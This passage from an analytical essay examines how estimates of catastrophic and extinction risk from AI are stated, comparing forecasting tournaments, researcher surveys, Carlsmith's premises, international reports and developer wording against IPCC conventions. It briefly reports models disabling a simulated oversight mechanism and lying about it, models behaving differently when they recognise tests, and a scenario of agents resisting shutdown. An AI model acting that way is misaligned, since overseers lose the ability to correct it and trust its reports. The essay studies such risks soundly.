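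More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Even a clear result would test only their views on AI capabilities, which are one part of any argument about extinction.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts asks a much larger group for its opinion. In late 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, and Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They gave different respondents different versions of the question about extinction:

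| What AI Impacts asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same outcome, caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI | 10% |
| The same outcome as in the first version, within the next 100 years | 5% |

The second event is a special case of the first, since AI could also destroy humanity while people still controlled it, for instance in a war. It can't be more probable, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have affected the answers more than the logic did. Naming a cause probably made a disaster seem more likely by helping respondents picture how it could happen.

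The time limit did not change the median. Respondents may have thought that any disaster would come within a century, or they may not have been thinking about dates. Neither answer gives a risk for the next ten years.

A median of 5% also reveals little about how much researchers disagree. Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave a probability of at least 10%. These figures describe opinion in 2023. AI Impacts published a further survey in September 2026, so anyone quoting the 5% should give its date.

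The event in these questions is broader than the one in the tournament, because "disempowerment" includes futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control of their affairs. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gives a widely quoted figure of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI over about a century, a category that is also broader than extinction. A newspaper that lists 0.38%, 3%, 5% and 10% together is therefore comparing answers to different questions, which accounts for some of the gap between the figures.

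### Carlsmith's six premises

Surveys and tournaments report what people believe but mostly not why. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a different approach in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first circulated in 2021. He split one route to disaster into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability |
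|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform humans at important tasks, at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
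| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole chain:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

This form lets a reader who disagrees change one number and see what happens. For example, the tournament's participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. Raising Carlsmith's first premise from 65% to 100% to reflect this would increase his total only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Faster progress might also leave less time to solve the problem in the third premise, but a reader would have to argue for that separately. This is a good reason not to treat the benchmark results as a direct test of anyone's extinction estimate.

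The total is also very sensitive to small changes in the same direction. Lowering the probability of each of the first five premises by ten percentage points gives a total of 1.8%, while raising each by ten points gives 12%. Few people could credibly claim to know these probabilities to within ten points. Carlsmith revised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022, and reviewers who worked through the same premises gave totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

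That range shows that the method can help people find the premise they disagree about without bringing them to agree on it. Multiplication may also bias the estimate downward, because cautious people tend to avoid extreme probabilities at each step, and six factors of 70% multiply to only about 12%. The calculation covers just one route to disaster and leaves out others, such as people deliberately using AI to make a biological weapon. Even for a reader who accepts every premise, then, 5% is a lower bound on all existential risk from AI by 2070.

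Carlsmith did not grade his evidence, but he explained his reasons for each premise at length. Readers can see, for example, that the 40% in the third premise comes from an argument about how hard an engineering problem will be, not from a count of past cases. In that respect, his essay is closer to the IPCC's traceable account than the survey or the tournament medians are.

### Two international assessments

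The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, is the closest equivalent in AI to an IPCC report. More than 100 experts contribute to it. The report treats "loss of control", in which AI systems escape human control and people can't readily regain it, as one of the most severe risks. Its description of how probable this is has changed with each edition.

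The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), distinguished three opinions. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it "likely to occur", and some saw a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because it would be so severe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept the first opinion but replaced the other two with one, saying that other experts see such scenarios as "sufficiently likely that they merit attention".

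"Likely to occur" would mean at least a 66% chance on the IPCC's scale, but a 1% chance could be "sufficiently likely" to merit attention if the outcome is bad enough. The change in wording between the two editions could mean that the most worried experts became less worried, although Bengio and colleagues also report that AI models got better at planning and at undermining oversight in the meantime. Or the writers may have just merged two groups to save space. Readers can't tell which from the published wording, but they could have if the range of experts' probabilities had been printed for each year.

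The word "plausible" is similarly ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that AI progress will slow down by 2030, that it will continue at its present rate and that it will accelerate dramatically. Those can't all be probable, so "plausible" here must mean something like Kent's "possible". They also report that some experts think human extinction is plausible and others don't. Two experts who both put the chance at 1% could disagree about that because one calls 1% plausible and the other doesn't.

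They are much better at describing the evidence. They explain that some AI risks, such as harm from fake images, now have robust evidence behind them, while others rest on models, laboratory studies and theory. For loss of control, they ask separately whether AI systems have the necessary capabilities, whether the systems tend to use those capabilities harmfully and whether people deploy them where they could cause harm. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. But the agents available at the time failed on long tasks and couldn't reliably copy themselves to new computers, so the writers concluded that current systems couldn't cause a loss of control.

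This account resembles what the IPCC asks of its authors, except that it doesn't end in a grade. Such a grade would need a date, because a statement about "current systems" goes out of date far sooner than one about ice sheets. The writers used evidence published before December 2025 and reported that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the length would have grown by a factor of about 2.7 in the ten months to October 2026. They also gave no time span for the risk, and they listed a lack of detailed "uncertainty estimation" among the gaps in the research.

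The second assessment is the *Preliminary Report* that the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published in July 2026, after about three months' work. The panel, a group of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It defined no scale for probability or confidence, so "may" could mean almost any probability above zero.

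It is also unclear what counts as a catastrophe. The panel gave one example of what could lead to catastrophe, novices using AI for malicious purposes, in a list that runs from fraud and disinformation to biotechnology. Most people wouldn't call fraud a catastrophe unless it brought down the financial system. The panel wrote elsewhere that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more autonomy, but didn't say how high the risk was to begin with. The phrase could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% or from 10% to 30%.

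The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did print forecasters' numbers on other subjects. In its findings on the economy, it cited a survey in which the median forecast was that AI would add about 1.2% a year to US productivity growth by 2030, or up to 2% if AI progressed rapidly, and it noted that economists' forecasts diverge widely. The panel could have reported the tournament's figures for catastrophe in the same way, without endorsing them and with a warning about how little supports them.

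In a section on evidence gaps, they listed areas in which they could not yet draw "confident scientific conclusions". These included AI's effect on productivity and jobs, and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state groups. They wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed for such misuse, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. This wording works rather like "low confidence", but nobody could mistake it for a low probability.

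Loss of control is not on the list. A reader used to the IPCC might infer that the panel could draw confident conclusions about it, but the panel introduced the list as examples and said elsewhere that reliable methods for keeping control are lacking. Because the panel did not grade every major finding, readers can't tell whether an omission reflects a judgment. The panel could add these grades in its next annual report, which is due to inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the UN's page on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

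### The words that developers use

AI developers know the most about their own models, and their statements have the most immediate effects because they decide whether to release a model. They often say that they cannot rule out a risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

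The phrase "cannot rule out" suits a company that adds safeguards whenever it can't exclude a danger, because the company doesn't need to estimate the probability first. But the phrase gives readers almost no information about the size of the risk, as with the IPCC's two metres of sea-level rise. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the most serious on OpenAI's scale. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified it as the company's first model at that level. People who had taken "cannot rule out" to mean a remote chance were wrong within a month. The phrase also described only what the model could do. The chance that someone uses a critical capability to cause a disaster also depends on who gets access, what safeguards they face and how well their targets are defended.

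Anthropic has used words that sound more like probabilities. In July 2026 it described the overall alignment risk from its model Claude Opus 5 as "very low", and in September it described the misalignment risk from Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". Readers can't safely conclude from this that the risk rose, because the two phrases may not belong to one scale or refer to the same event, and the change in wording may reflect a new definition or a more cautious author. The words alone also don't specify the size of the risk, since "low" could reasonably mean 5% for deleted files but far less for a catastrophe.

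The evidence behind such words is weaker if models behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, and that some behave differently as a result. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% credence that a new model has dangerous tendencies, and its tests would expose nine out of ten such models with no false alarms. If the tests find nothing, the developer's credence should fall to about 1%. But if dangerous models usually recognise the tests, so that the tests would expose only two in ten, the same result should lower the credence only to about 8%. A developer might honestly write "low" in both cases, so readers need to know how good the tests were as well as what they found.

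The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that developers set their own risk thresholds, without standard tests or external verification. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and these differ in the risks they cover, how they define their thresholds, and what happens when a model crosses one. Two companies could therefore use the same word for different levels of danger.

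The EU has begun to ask for more in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the chapter on safety and security, companies with the most capable models commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, a category that includes loss of control and help with cyberattacks or weapons. They must also explain why they consider the remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. This last requirement is valuable because companies must put into a sentence, with the reason, roughly what the UK government's analysts try to convey with their rating for "soundness and stability".

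The Code lets companies state their estimates in numbers, words or a mixture, and its examples range from a single label such as "moderate" to a numerical range for both probability and damage. One example pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact and attaches no range to either word. A company that followed it could leave readers to guess what probability it meant, as the State Department had to with "serious possibility" in 1951. Companies also have some freedom in defining the event, and a different definition can change the probability from one in a billion to 63%, as the chatbot example shows. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* adds that someone who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation could understate the risk by using the low end of an uncertain estimate.

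These authors' headline statements differ even in which basic facts they include. Whether the authors should all use one scale, or avoid such estimates altogether, is a separate question. The table below considers each statement as most readers see it, without the chapters, appendices or test results behind it.

| Source | Event | Time span | Probability | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
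| Tournament of 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Extinction caused by AI, defined precisely | By 2100 | 3% (experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) | Not stated |
| AI Impacts survey of 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years in one version, none in the others | 5% or 10%, depending on the version | Not stated |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | About 5%, later more than 10% | Not graded, but each premise is open to inspection |
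| Bengio and colleagues | Loss of control, from costly to fatal for humanity | Not stated | Expert opinion "varies greatly" | Described in words, without a grade |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | "Catastrophic outcomes", not defined | Not stated | "May" | Not stated for this claim |
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | "Critical" cyber capability, not harm | Not stated | "Cannot rule out" | Not stated |
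| Anthropic on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Alignment or misalignment risk | Not stated | "Very low", then "low" | Not stated |

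## Should a verbal scale govern estimates of catastrophic AI risk?

Someone who wants reports on AI risk to follow the IPCC could be asking for any of three rules. One fixes what probability words mean, another makes authors grade the evidence behind each estimate, and the last forbids them to publish a probability when that grade is low. The IPCC's guidance contains a version of all three, but a panel or a regulator could adopt one without the others. Suppose an author thinks there is a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and has little evidence for it. Each rule would lead to a different statement:

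| Rule | What the author could publish |
|---|---|
| Fix the words | "Extremely unlikely (0–5%)" |
| Grade the evidence | "3% (limited evidence, low agreement)" |
| Withhold weakly supported probabilities | "Limited evidence, low agreement", with an explanation |

### Fixing the words

*AIS terminology proposal* (Egg Syntax, 2024), posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that AI safety researchers should use the IPCC's ten terms whenever they describe a probability in words, especially in position papers and other writing for the public. They could still give numbers, which Egg Syntax thinks is usually better. The proposal assumes that most laypeople who disagree with the field are confused in good faith, so clearer language would help them. The IPCC's terms are an obvious choice because another field already uses them and they have survived decades of public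 controversy.

The terms have lasted, but in experiments most people misread them even with the official table in front of them. One commenter suggested putting a number or range in brackets after the word, as in "likely (75%)". Egg Syntax agreed that this would often be an improvement, and it is the change that helped readers in the experiments.

Another commenter pointed to the British government's scale, whose ranges don't overlap. Egg Syntax leaned towards the IPCC's for discussing risk, because researchers more often want to say that something is at least 66% likely than that it is 56–70% likely. That works for probable events, but the IPCC's four terms for improbable events all have ranges that start at zero. A company can therefore use the scale to reassure the public that the chance of a disaster is at most 5%, but a scientist who wants to warn the public has no term for "at least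 5%". On the British scale, "highly unlikely" means about 10–20%, which commits the author to a minimum as well as a maximum.

Egg Syntax thought the best objection was that the scale is too coarse for extreme probabilities, since it doesn't distinguish 99% from 99.99%, and suggested that authors might need numbers there. But many estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are near the bottom of the scale, so authors who followed this advice would rarely use the scale to describe the gravest risk.

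A rule about words is easy to impose because nobody has to judge the evidence. A panel could adopt it as house style, or a regulator could require developers to print a range beside any probability word in a safety report. A company that called a risk "low" would then have to add what it meant, such as "under 1% a year". Companies reluctant to commit to a range would probably switch to phrases like "cannot rule out", so the rule would have to cover those too. Some authors would also invent a range to comply. But a company that calls a risk low with no range in mind has told its readers very little, and they are better off knowing that.

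### Grading the evidence

A printed range still doesn't show what supports it. Klee, a blogger who called for an IPCC-like report on when AI will match human intelligence, complained that forecasters give a 60% chance of this happening by 2043 and justify it with phrases like "it seems likely". Readers may then treat the figure like a weather forecaster's 60% chance of rain, and they can't tell how it would change with better data or a better model. Klee wanted authors to use broad ranges and to separate doubt about the data from doubt about the model.

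Klee believed that the IPCC's two scales already separate what the models show from the quality of the data, with "likely" describing the first and "medium confidence" the second. The IPCC doesn't mean either term that way. If someone who admires the scheme and wants to copy it can misread it, other readers will too. But the distinction he wanted would be useful for AI. A single grade for a whole risk estimate would hide the fact that researchers could have good data on how often a model disables a simulated oversight mechanism, but only a rough argument that such behaviour would lead to a catastrophe.

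*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, argues that a probability doesn't have to convey how much its author knows. People answer "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism and whether drinking monkey blood does, although there are dozens of excellent studies on vaccines and none on monkey blood. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind an answer can ask.

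This is a good defence of giving a number in conversation. But a minister reading a report can't easily question a hundred authors, and the evidence behind the number matters if she has to choose between acting now and paying for more research. Alexander himself says people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars landings, and those more lightly than a forecast of tomorrow's rain. Readers would learn from a published grade how lightly the authors hold their own probabilities.

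People who want an "IPCC for AI" have proposed other ways to express doubt. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, should build this consensus. He praises the IPCC for using calibrated terms when its authors can't reach consensus, and for describing alternative interpretations. Only the second practice reliably shows readers that the authors disagree. A panel of the tournament's experts and superforecasters could settle on "extremely unlikely", and readers wouldn't learn that one group's median was eight times the other's.

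Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended that the UN panel's main report include every credible position on an issue, partly because this would reveal the underlying uncertainty. This tells readers more than "low agreement" would, because it shows how far apart the positions are. But somebody has to decide which positions are credible. Reviewers of Carlsmith's argument gave overall probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and a report that contained only that range would be of little use.

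Grading has its own problems. IPCC authors apply their grades inconsistently, and readers can mistake "low confidence" for a low probability. A panel could avoid most of this confusion by writing "limited evidence" instead, which sounds like a comment on the research. It could reduce the inconsistency by publishing criteria, as medicine does with GRADE, an evidence-scoring system that Bommasani mentions. The criteria would have to cover kinds of evidence that are less common in medicine, such as chains of argument and tests on models that will be obsolete within a year.

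Most estimates of AI catastrophe would also get the lowest grade at first, so the grade wouldn't help readers choose between them. It would still separate them from estimates of better-studied harms and help readers notice if the evidence improved.

### The case for ignoring the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should give these probabilities no weight. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that people can in principle assign a probability to a unique event. What they object to is using one to justify a policy when nobody can explain it. A tipster doesn't owe anyone reasons for the odds on a horse. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly, because of a forecast, does owe them reasons. The essay considers three ways in which a forecaster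 might persuade a sceptic, and rejects all of them for extinction from AI:

1. Counting similar past cases fails because there is no suitable reference class, the set of cases to count.
2. Deriving the probability from a theory fails because there is no accepted theory.
3. Relying on the forecaster's track record fails because nobody can test skill at forecasting such an event.

A car insurer can estimate risk from a reference class, such as accidents among drivers in the same city. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these helps us predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, though they acknowledge that the difference from car insurance is one of degree. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that Greece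 leaving the euro would have been unprecedented, but forecasters could still compare it with failed negotiations or with countries withdrawing from international agreements.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied that many serious risks lack a clear reference class. Nuclear weapons, for example, have been used in only one war, though there have been several close calls. James Acton, who wrote about nuclear risk for the forecasting website Metaculus, compared forecasting nuclear use to predicting a modern US election from the results before 1804, yet still thought it worth trying. Governments have to plan for nuclear war, so a missing reference class can't be a reason to ignore a risk. But Acton's comparison also suggests that the forecasts could be very wrong, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim.

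Alexander answers that everyone knows something relevant. If people knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world, he says, they should put the chance at 50%. Most people find 50% absurd, and he thinks this shows that they are drawing on real knowledge, such as the fact that the world has survived every technology so far. His claim about total ignorance is doubtful, and the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* attacked it. Someone who knew nothing could just as well list three outcomes (extinction, survival in control and survival without control) and give each a third, much as the collector's probabilities depended on whether she thought about diameter or area. Alexander is right that people have some relevant knowledge, but while it might rule out 50%, it hardly helps anyone choose between 3% and one in a million.

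Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk lack the kind of theory that supports estimates of asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, researchers have assumed that a system as capable as a person needs about as much computation as the brain. That assumption is shaky, and it does not show whether people would lose control.

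The essay adds that even a forecaster with a good model would have to guess the chance that the model was wrong. This is also true of asteroids, but as Ord and colleagues' formula showed, the share of the final probability that comes from the guess differs. For AI, nearly all of the probability comes from the guess. That is a strong reason to disclose this next to the number, but a weaker reason to ignore the number, since the alternative is usually someone else's unstated guess.

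Scoring forecasters cannot, in practice, show whether they overestimate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%. They calculate that, under the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the more accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of a better score.

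That figure applies only if the two people forecast different events, so that luck affects each score separately. If they answer the same questions, as people do in a tournament, most of the luck cancels out and the figure falls to roughly 80,000. A more direct check needs far fewer events. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If her probabilities were right, there was only about a 5% chance of that result. So researchers can catch people who exaggerate rare risks if they have hundreds of rare events to check. For extinction from AI, they would also need those events to resemble it, so the problem of the missing reference class remains.

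Alexander's best evidence for forecasters is Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests. When it gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, a trader will do better in the long run using 17% than some other number. But people know this because questions about impeachment get answered. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters somewhat more than AI experts because forecasting experts have generally beaten specialists. But on the tournament's four AI questions answered so far, the specialists did better.

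### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates exaggerate the risk. They argue that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that talk of doom can signal loyalty among people who work on AI safety. They also say that the forecasting community overlaps strongly with effective altruism, although the overlap was much greater among the tournament's experts than among its superforecasters.

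Scoring rules might add to the problem. The logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigned 0% to something that then happens. Someone unsure whether a risk is 1% or one in a million therefore has a reason to report a figure near the top of that range. If she thinks the two equally plausible, their average is about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. But she isn't exaggerating if she reports 0.5%, because she should also use that average when making decisions.

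The essay sets aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk because it places the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. This principle is more convincing for speech or religion than for an activity that might kill bystanders. Few people think a chemical plant's neighbours must prove that it will explode before anyone can inspect it.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help across a wide range of possible risks, even if the true risk is negligible, rather than policies based on the estimates. Lempert and colleagues recommend something similar under deep uncertainty. But Narayanan and Kapoor also reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Hickman asked how much the risk would increase, and what range of estimates their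 preferred policies could cope with. These are fair questions, because ranking policies by their effect on extinction requires the kind of judgement that they say nobody can justify. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismissed their whole essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning. That seems unfair, since they grant the Bayesian point and dispute the evidence.

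Another reader pointed out that everyone's estimates, such as "3% by 2100", mix the danger with the forecaster's guess about how people will respond. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out what people might do about an asteroid, and climate scientists can project warming assuming no new policy. AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. Someone might say 1% because she expects strict regulation, and a politician might then cite her estimate as a reason not to regulate.

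Probabilities could still be useful here if a panel attached conditions to them. It could ask experts for the chance of catastrophe if developers keep their present safeguards, and again if outside inspectors have to approve each new model. A government could learn more from the difference between the answers than from a single figure, although both answers would still be guesses.

Narayanan and Kapoor would let forecasters keep publishing, but they want each forecast to come with its method and evidence, and they want policymakers to ignore surveys that report only averages. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* similarly proposes that people dismiss long-range forecasts with low confidence scores and concentrate on harms they can already observe. A regulator who followed either proposal would still have to decide what to do about AI, but without one of the few inputs that critics can check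 for consistency.

An example from Hickman shows how numerical estimates can be checked for consistency. A sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times her stated figure. If she had said only that the risk was negligible and that an attack would worry her, nobody could have spotted the mistake.

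### The tournament medians under the IPCC's rules

Suppose an IPCC chapter team had to report on extinction from AI by 2100, with the 2022 tournament as its main source. Narayanan and Kapoor give the spread of the forecasts as well as the medians. These are the narrowest IPCC terms that would fit:

| Forecast | Probability | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 75th percentile | 12% | Unlikely |
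| AI experts, median | 3% | Extremely unlikely |
| AI experts, 25th percentile | 0.25% | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 1% | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Superforecasters, 25th percentile | Close to zero | Exceptionally unlikely |

The experts' median of 12% for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity would be "unlikely", and the superforecasters' 2% would be "extremely unlikely". A team using one term for the middle half of the experts' extinction forecasts would have to choose "unlikely", which also covers a 33% chance.

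Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors consider reporting the opposite outcome too, because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving. For AI risk, doing so makes the words sound even more reassuring. AI is "extremely likely" not to wipe out humanity this century on the experts' median, and "virtually certain" not to on the superforecasters' median. Yet an outcome can be "extremely likely" and still leave a risk that most people would refuse to take, such as when boarding a plane.

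The lowest term causes the most trouble, because it covers both one chance in a hundred and one in a million. Imagine a country of 50 million people whose government will spend up to £2 million to save a life. It is considering a safety measure that costs £1 billion and would cut the chance of extinction from AI by a tenth.

| Chance of extinction | IPCC term | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
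|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Extremely unlikely | 150,000 | About £6,700 |
| 1% | Exceptionally unlikely | 50,000 | £20,000 |
| 0.38% | Exceptionally unlikely | 19,000 | About £53,000 |
| 1 in a million | Exceptionally unlikely | 5 | £200 million |

The government should pay if the chance is above one in 10,000. The experts and the superforecasters disagree by a factor of eight and get different words, but on either group's median the measure is well worth the money. One in 100 and one in a million get the same word and lead to opposite decisions. A panel could add more terms at the bottom of the scale, but readers already struggle with "very unlikely", and nobody has shown that they could tell apart three or four stronger versions of it. Below 1%, authors need numbers. (The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the measure would cut the risk by a tenth, which may be as hard to estimate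 as the risk.)

In any case, the IPCC's rules would probably not let the team use a likelihood word. Criteria E and F both call for high or very high confidence, although both accept expert judgement as a basis for probabilities and F mentions formal quantitative surveys of experts, which is roughly what the tournament was. The evidence on extinction is limited and agreement on the 3% is low, and for that combination authors may give only the evidence and agreement terms. That leaves the team with no confidence level to attach, so it also cannot publish the likelihood with an explicit lower one.

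The other criteria don't help much. Criterion D is for a quantity's range of values, such as degrees of warming, but the tournament produced a range of opinions about one event. Criterion C requires an order of magnitude, but the upper-quartile expert and lower-quartile superforecaster estimates differ by at least a factor of 100. Under criterion B, the team might express confidence in a related claim, for example that giving AI agents more autonomy raises the risk of losing control of them. For extinction itself, criterion A fits best, since it covers outcomes whose causes scientists understand poorly or can't measure. The team would write something like: "Whether AI could cause human extinction by 2100 depends on how capable it becomes, whether developers can control its aims, and how much power people give it (limited evidence, low agreement)."

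A determined team could get round this by making a vaguer claim. At least three quarters of the forecasters in each group put the chance of extinction at 12% or less, so they would presumably agree that it is "unlikely". With high agreement and limited evidence, a team may give a confidence level or a probability "when possible", so it might publish "unlikely (low confidence)". Other scientists might not agree, since the tournament's experts weren't representative of their fields. Many readers would also take "unlikely" and "low confidence" as two separate reasons not to worry.

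Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that authors can frame findings to avoid either false alarms or missed dangers, and that the choice affects what readers notice. Criterion E mainly guards against false alarms. That is sensible for a scientific body whose reputation depends on being right, but a government deciding how to prepare for a disaster will usually care more about missed dangers.

### Four ways to publish the estimate

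A panel that wanted to report the tournament's result could choose between four formats:

| Format | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | "AI is extremely unlikely to cause human extinction by 2100." | Authors can agree on it easily | Sounds dismissive and hides the disagreement |
| Number only | "There is a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100." | Readers can use it in a decision | Looks better supported than it is |
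| Range with an evidence grade | "Half the AI experts in a 2022 tournament said 0.25–12%, and most superforecasters said 1% or less. The evidence is limited." | Shows both the odds and their weakness | People may quote only one end |
| Evidence grade with a scenario | "The evidence is limited. In one scenario, companies let AI agents run power grids, and the agents resist attempts to switch them off." | Helps people plan without agreed odds | Gives no help in deciding how much to spend |

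Alexander gives a good example of how words alone can hide large differences in probability. It is "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, even though the first would take extraordinary luck and the second would take new physics. He concludes that a list of words long enough to mark such differences would be strictly worse than a percentage.

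Numbers also show change better than words do. On 28 January 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". According to *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, people take that phrase to mean anything from 21% to 84%. Hickman reports that forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% on the day Biden spoke and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Hickman worked for Metaculus and chose a question on which its forecasters did well, so this isn't evidence that they usually do. But a reader could have followed the rising risk in the numbers, whereas headlines from the same weeks said that Russia "probably won't" or "will not" invade.

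A number on its own can still mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would call themselves optimists only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. In their view, this shows that experts turn vague fears into numbers and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague feelings. But the example could equally support using numbers. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have known that she meant a 15% chance of doom.

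The scenario format suits people who must prepare for particular events, such as the operators of a power grid. It may also make the event seem more probable than it is. In AI Impacts' survey, the median probability given for a disaster doubled when the question named a cause, and a vivid story could easily have a larger effect.

For a panel's headline finding, the range with an evidence grade seems best. A government can use it to compare costs, as in the example of the £1 billion measure, and can see from the grade that the answer could change. The panel also doesn't have to endorse either group. Someone will quote the 12% and leave out the rest, but people already quote single figures from these surveys, and the panel would at least give careful readers something better. A scenario in the next paragraph could explain what the range refers to.

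### Who would assign the grades

According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, industry produced 51 notable models in 2023 and academia 15. Companies also control much of the data on AI's effects and publish very little of it. Without access to that data, an outside panel would have trouble grading the evidence.

An AI developer about to release a model would like a high confidence grade for its finding that the risk is low. If the rules also required it to withhold weakly supported probabilities, it would have a reason to avoid research into the worst outcomes, because with too little evidence it would never have to publish an alarming number. A ban on such probabilities is therefore much more dangerous when applied to developers than to a panel like the IPCC, whose authors don't profit from leaving risks unstudied.

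Other fields also rely on self-assessment. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* notes that governments assess their own nuclear risks and report to the International Atomic Energy Agency. This uses local knowledge, but the quality varies, reports can be late or incomplete, and the system needs strong central oversight. It would be reasonable for AI developers to hand over their test results and their own probability estimates, and for outsiders to grade the evidence.

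Morse and colleagues propose filling the UN panel's main expert committee with people who have no direct ties to industry or government. Companies would sit on an advisory council, and each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. But the pool of independent experts is shrinking. According to the OECD article, 42% of people with AI doctorates stayed in academia in 2011, compared with fewer than 20% in 2022.

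Governments could interfere as well. Under Morse and colleagues' plan, a council of 40 member states could add dissenting footnotes, and a two-thirds majority could change the report's wording. If the grades counted as wording, 27 governments could turn "robust evidence" into "limited evidence". The panel would do better to let governments object in footnotes but not change the grades. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, recommended several complementary assessments because no single one could meet every need. According to the OECD article, the UN could build political agreement slowly while a separate body reported on extreme risks more often. That separate body seems better suited to do the grading.

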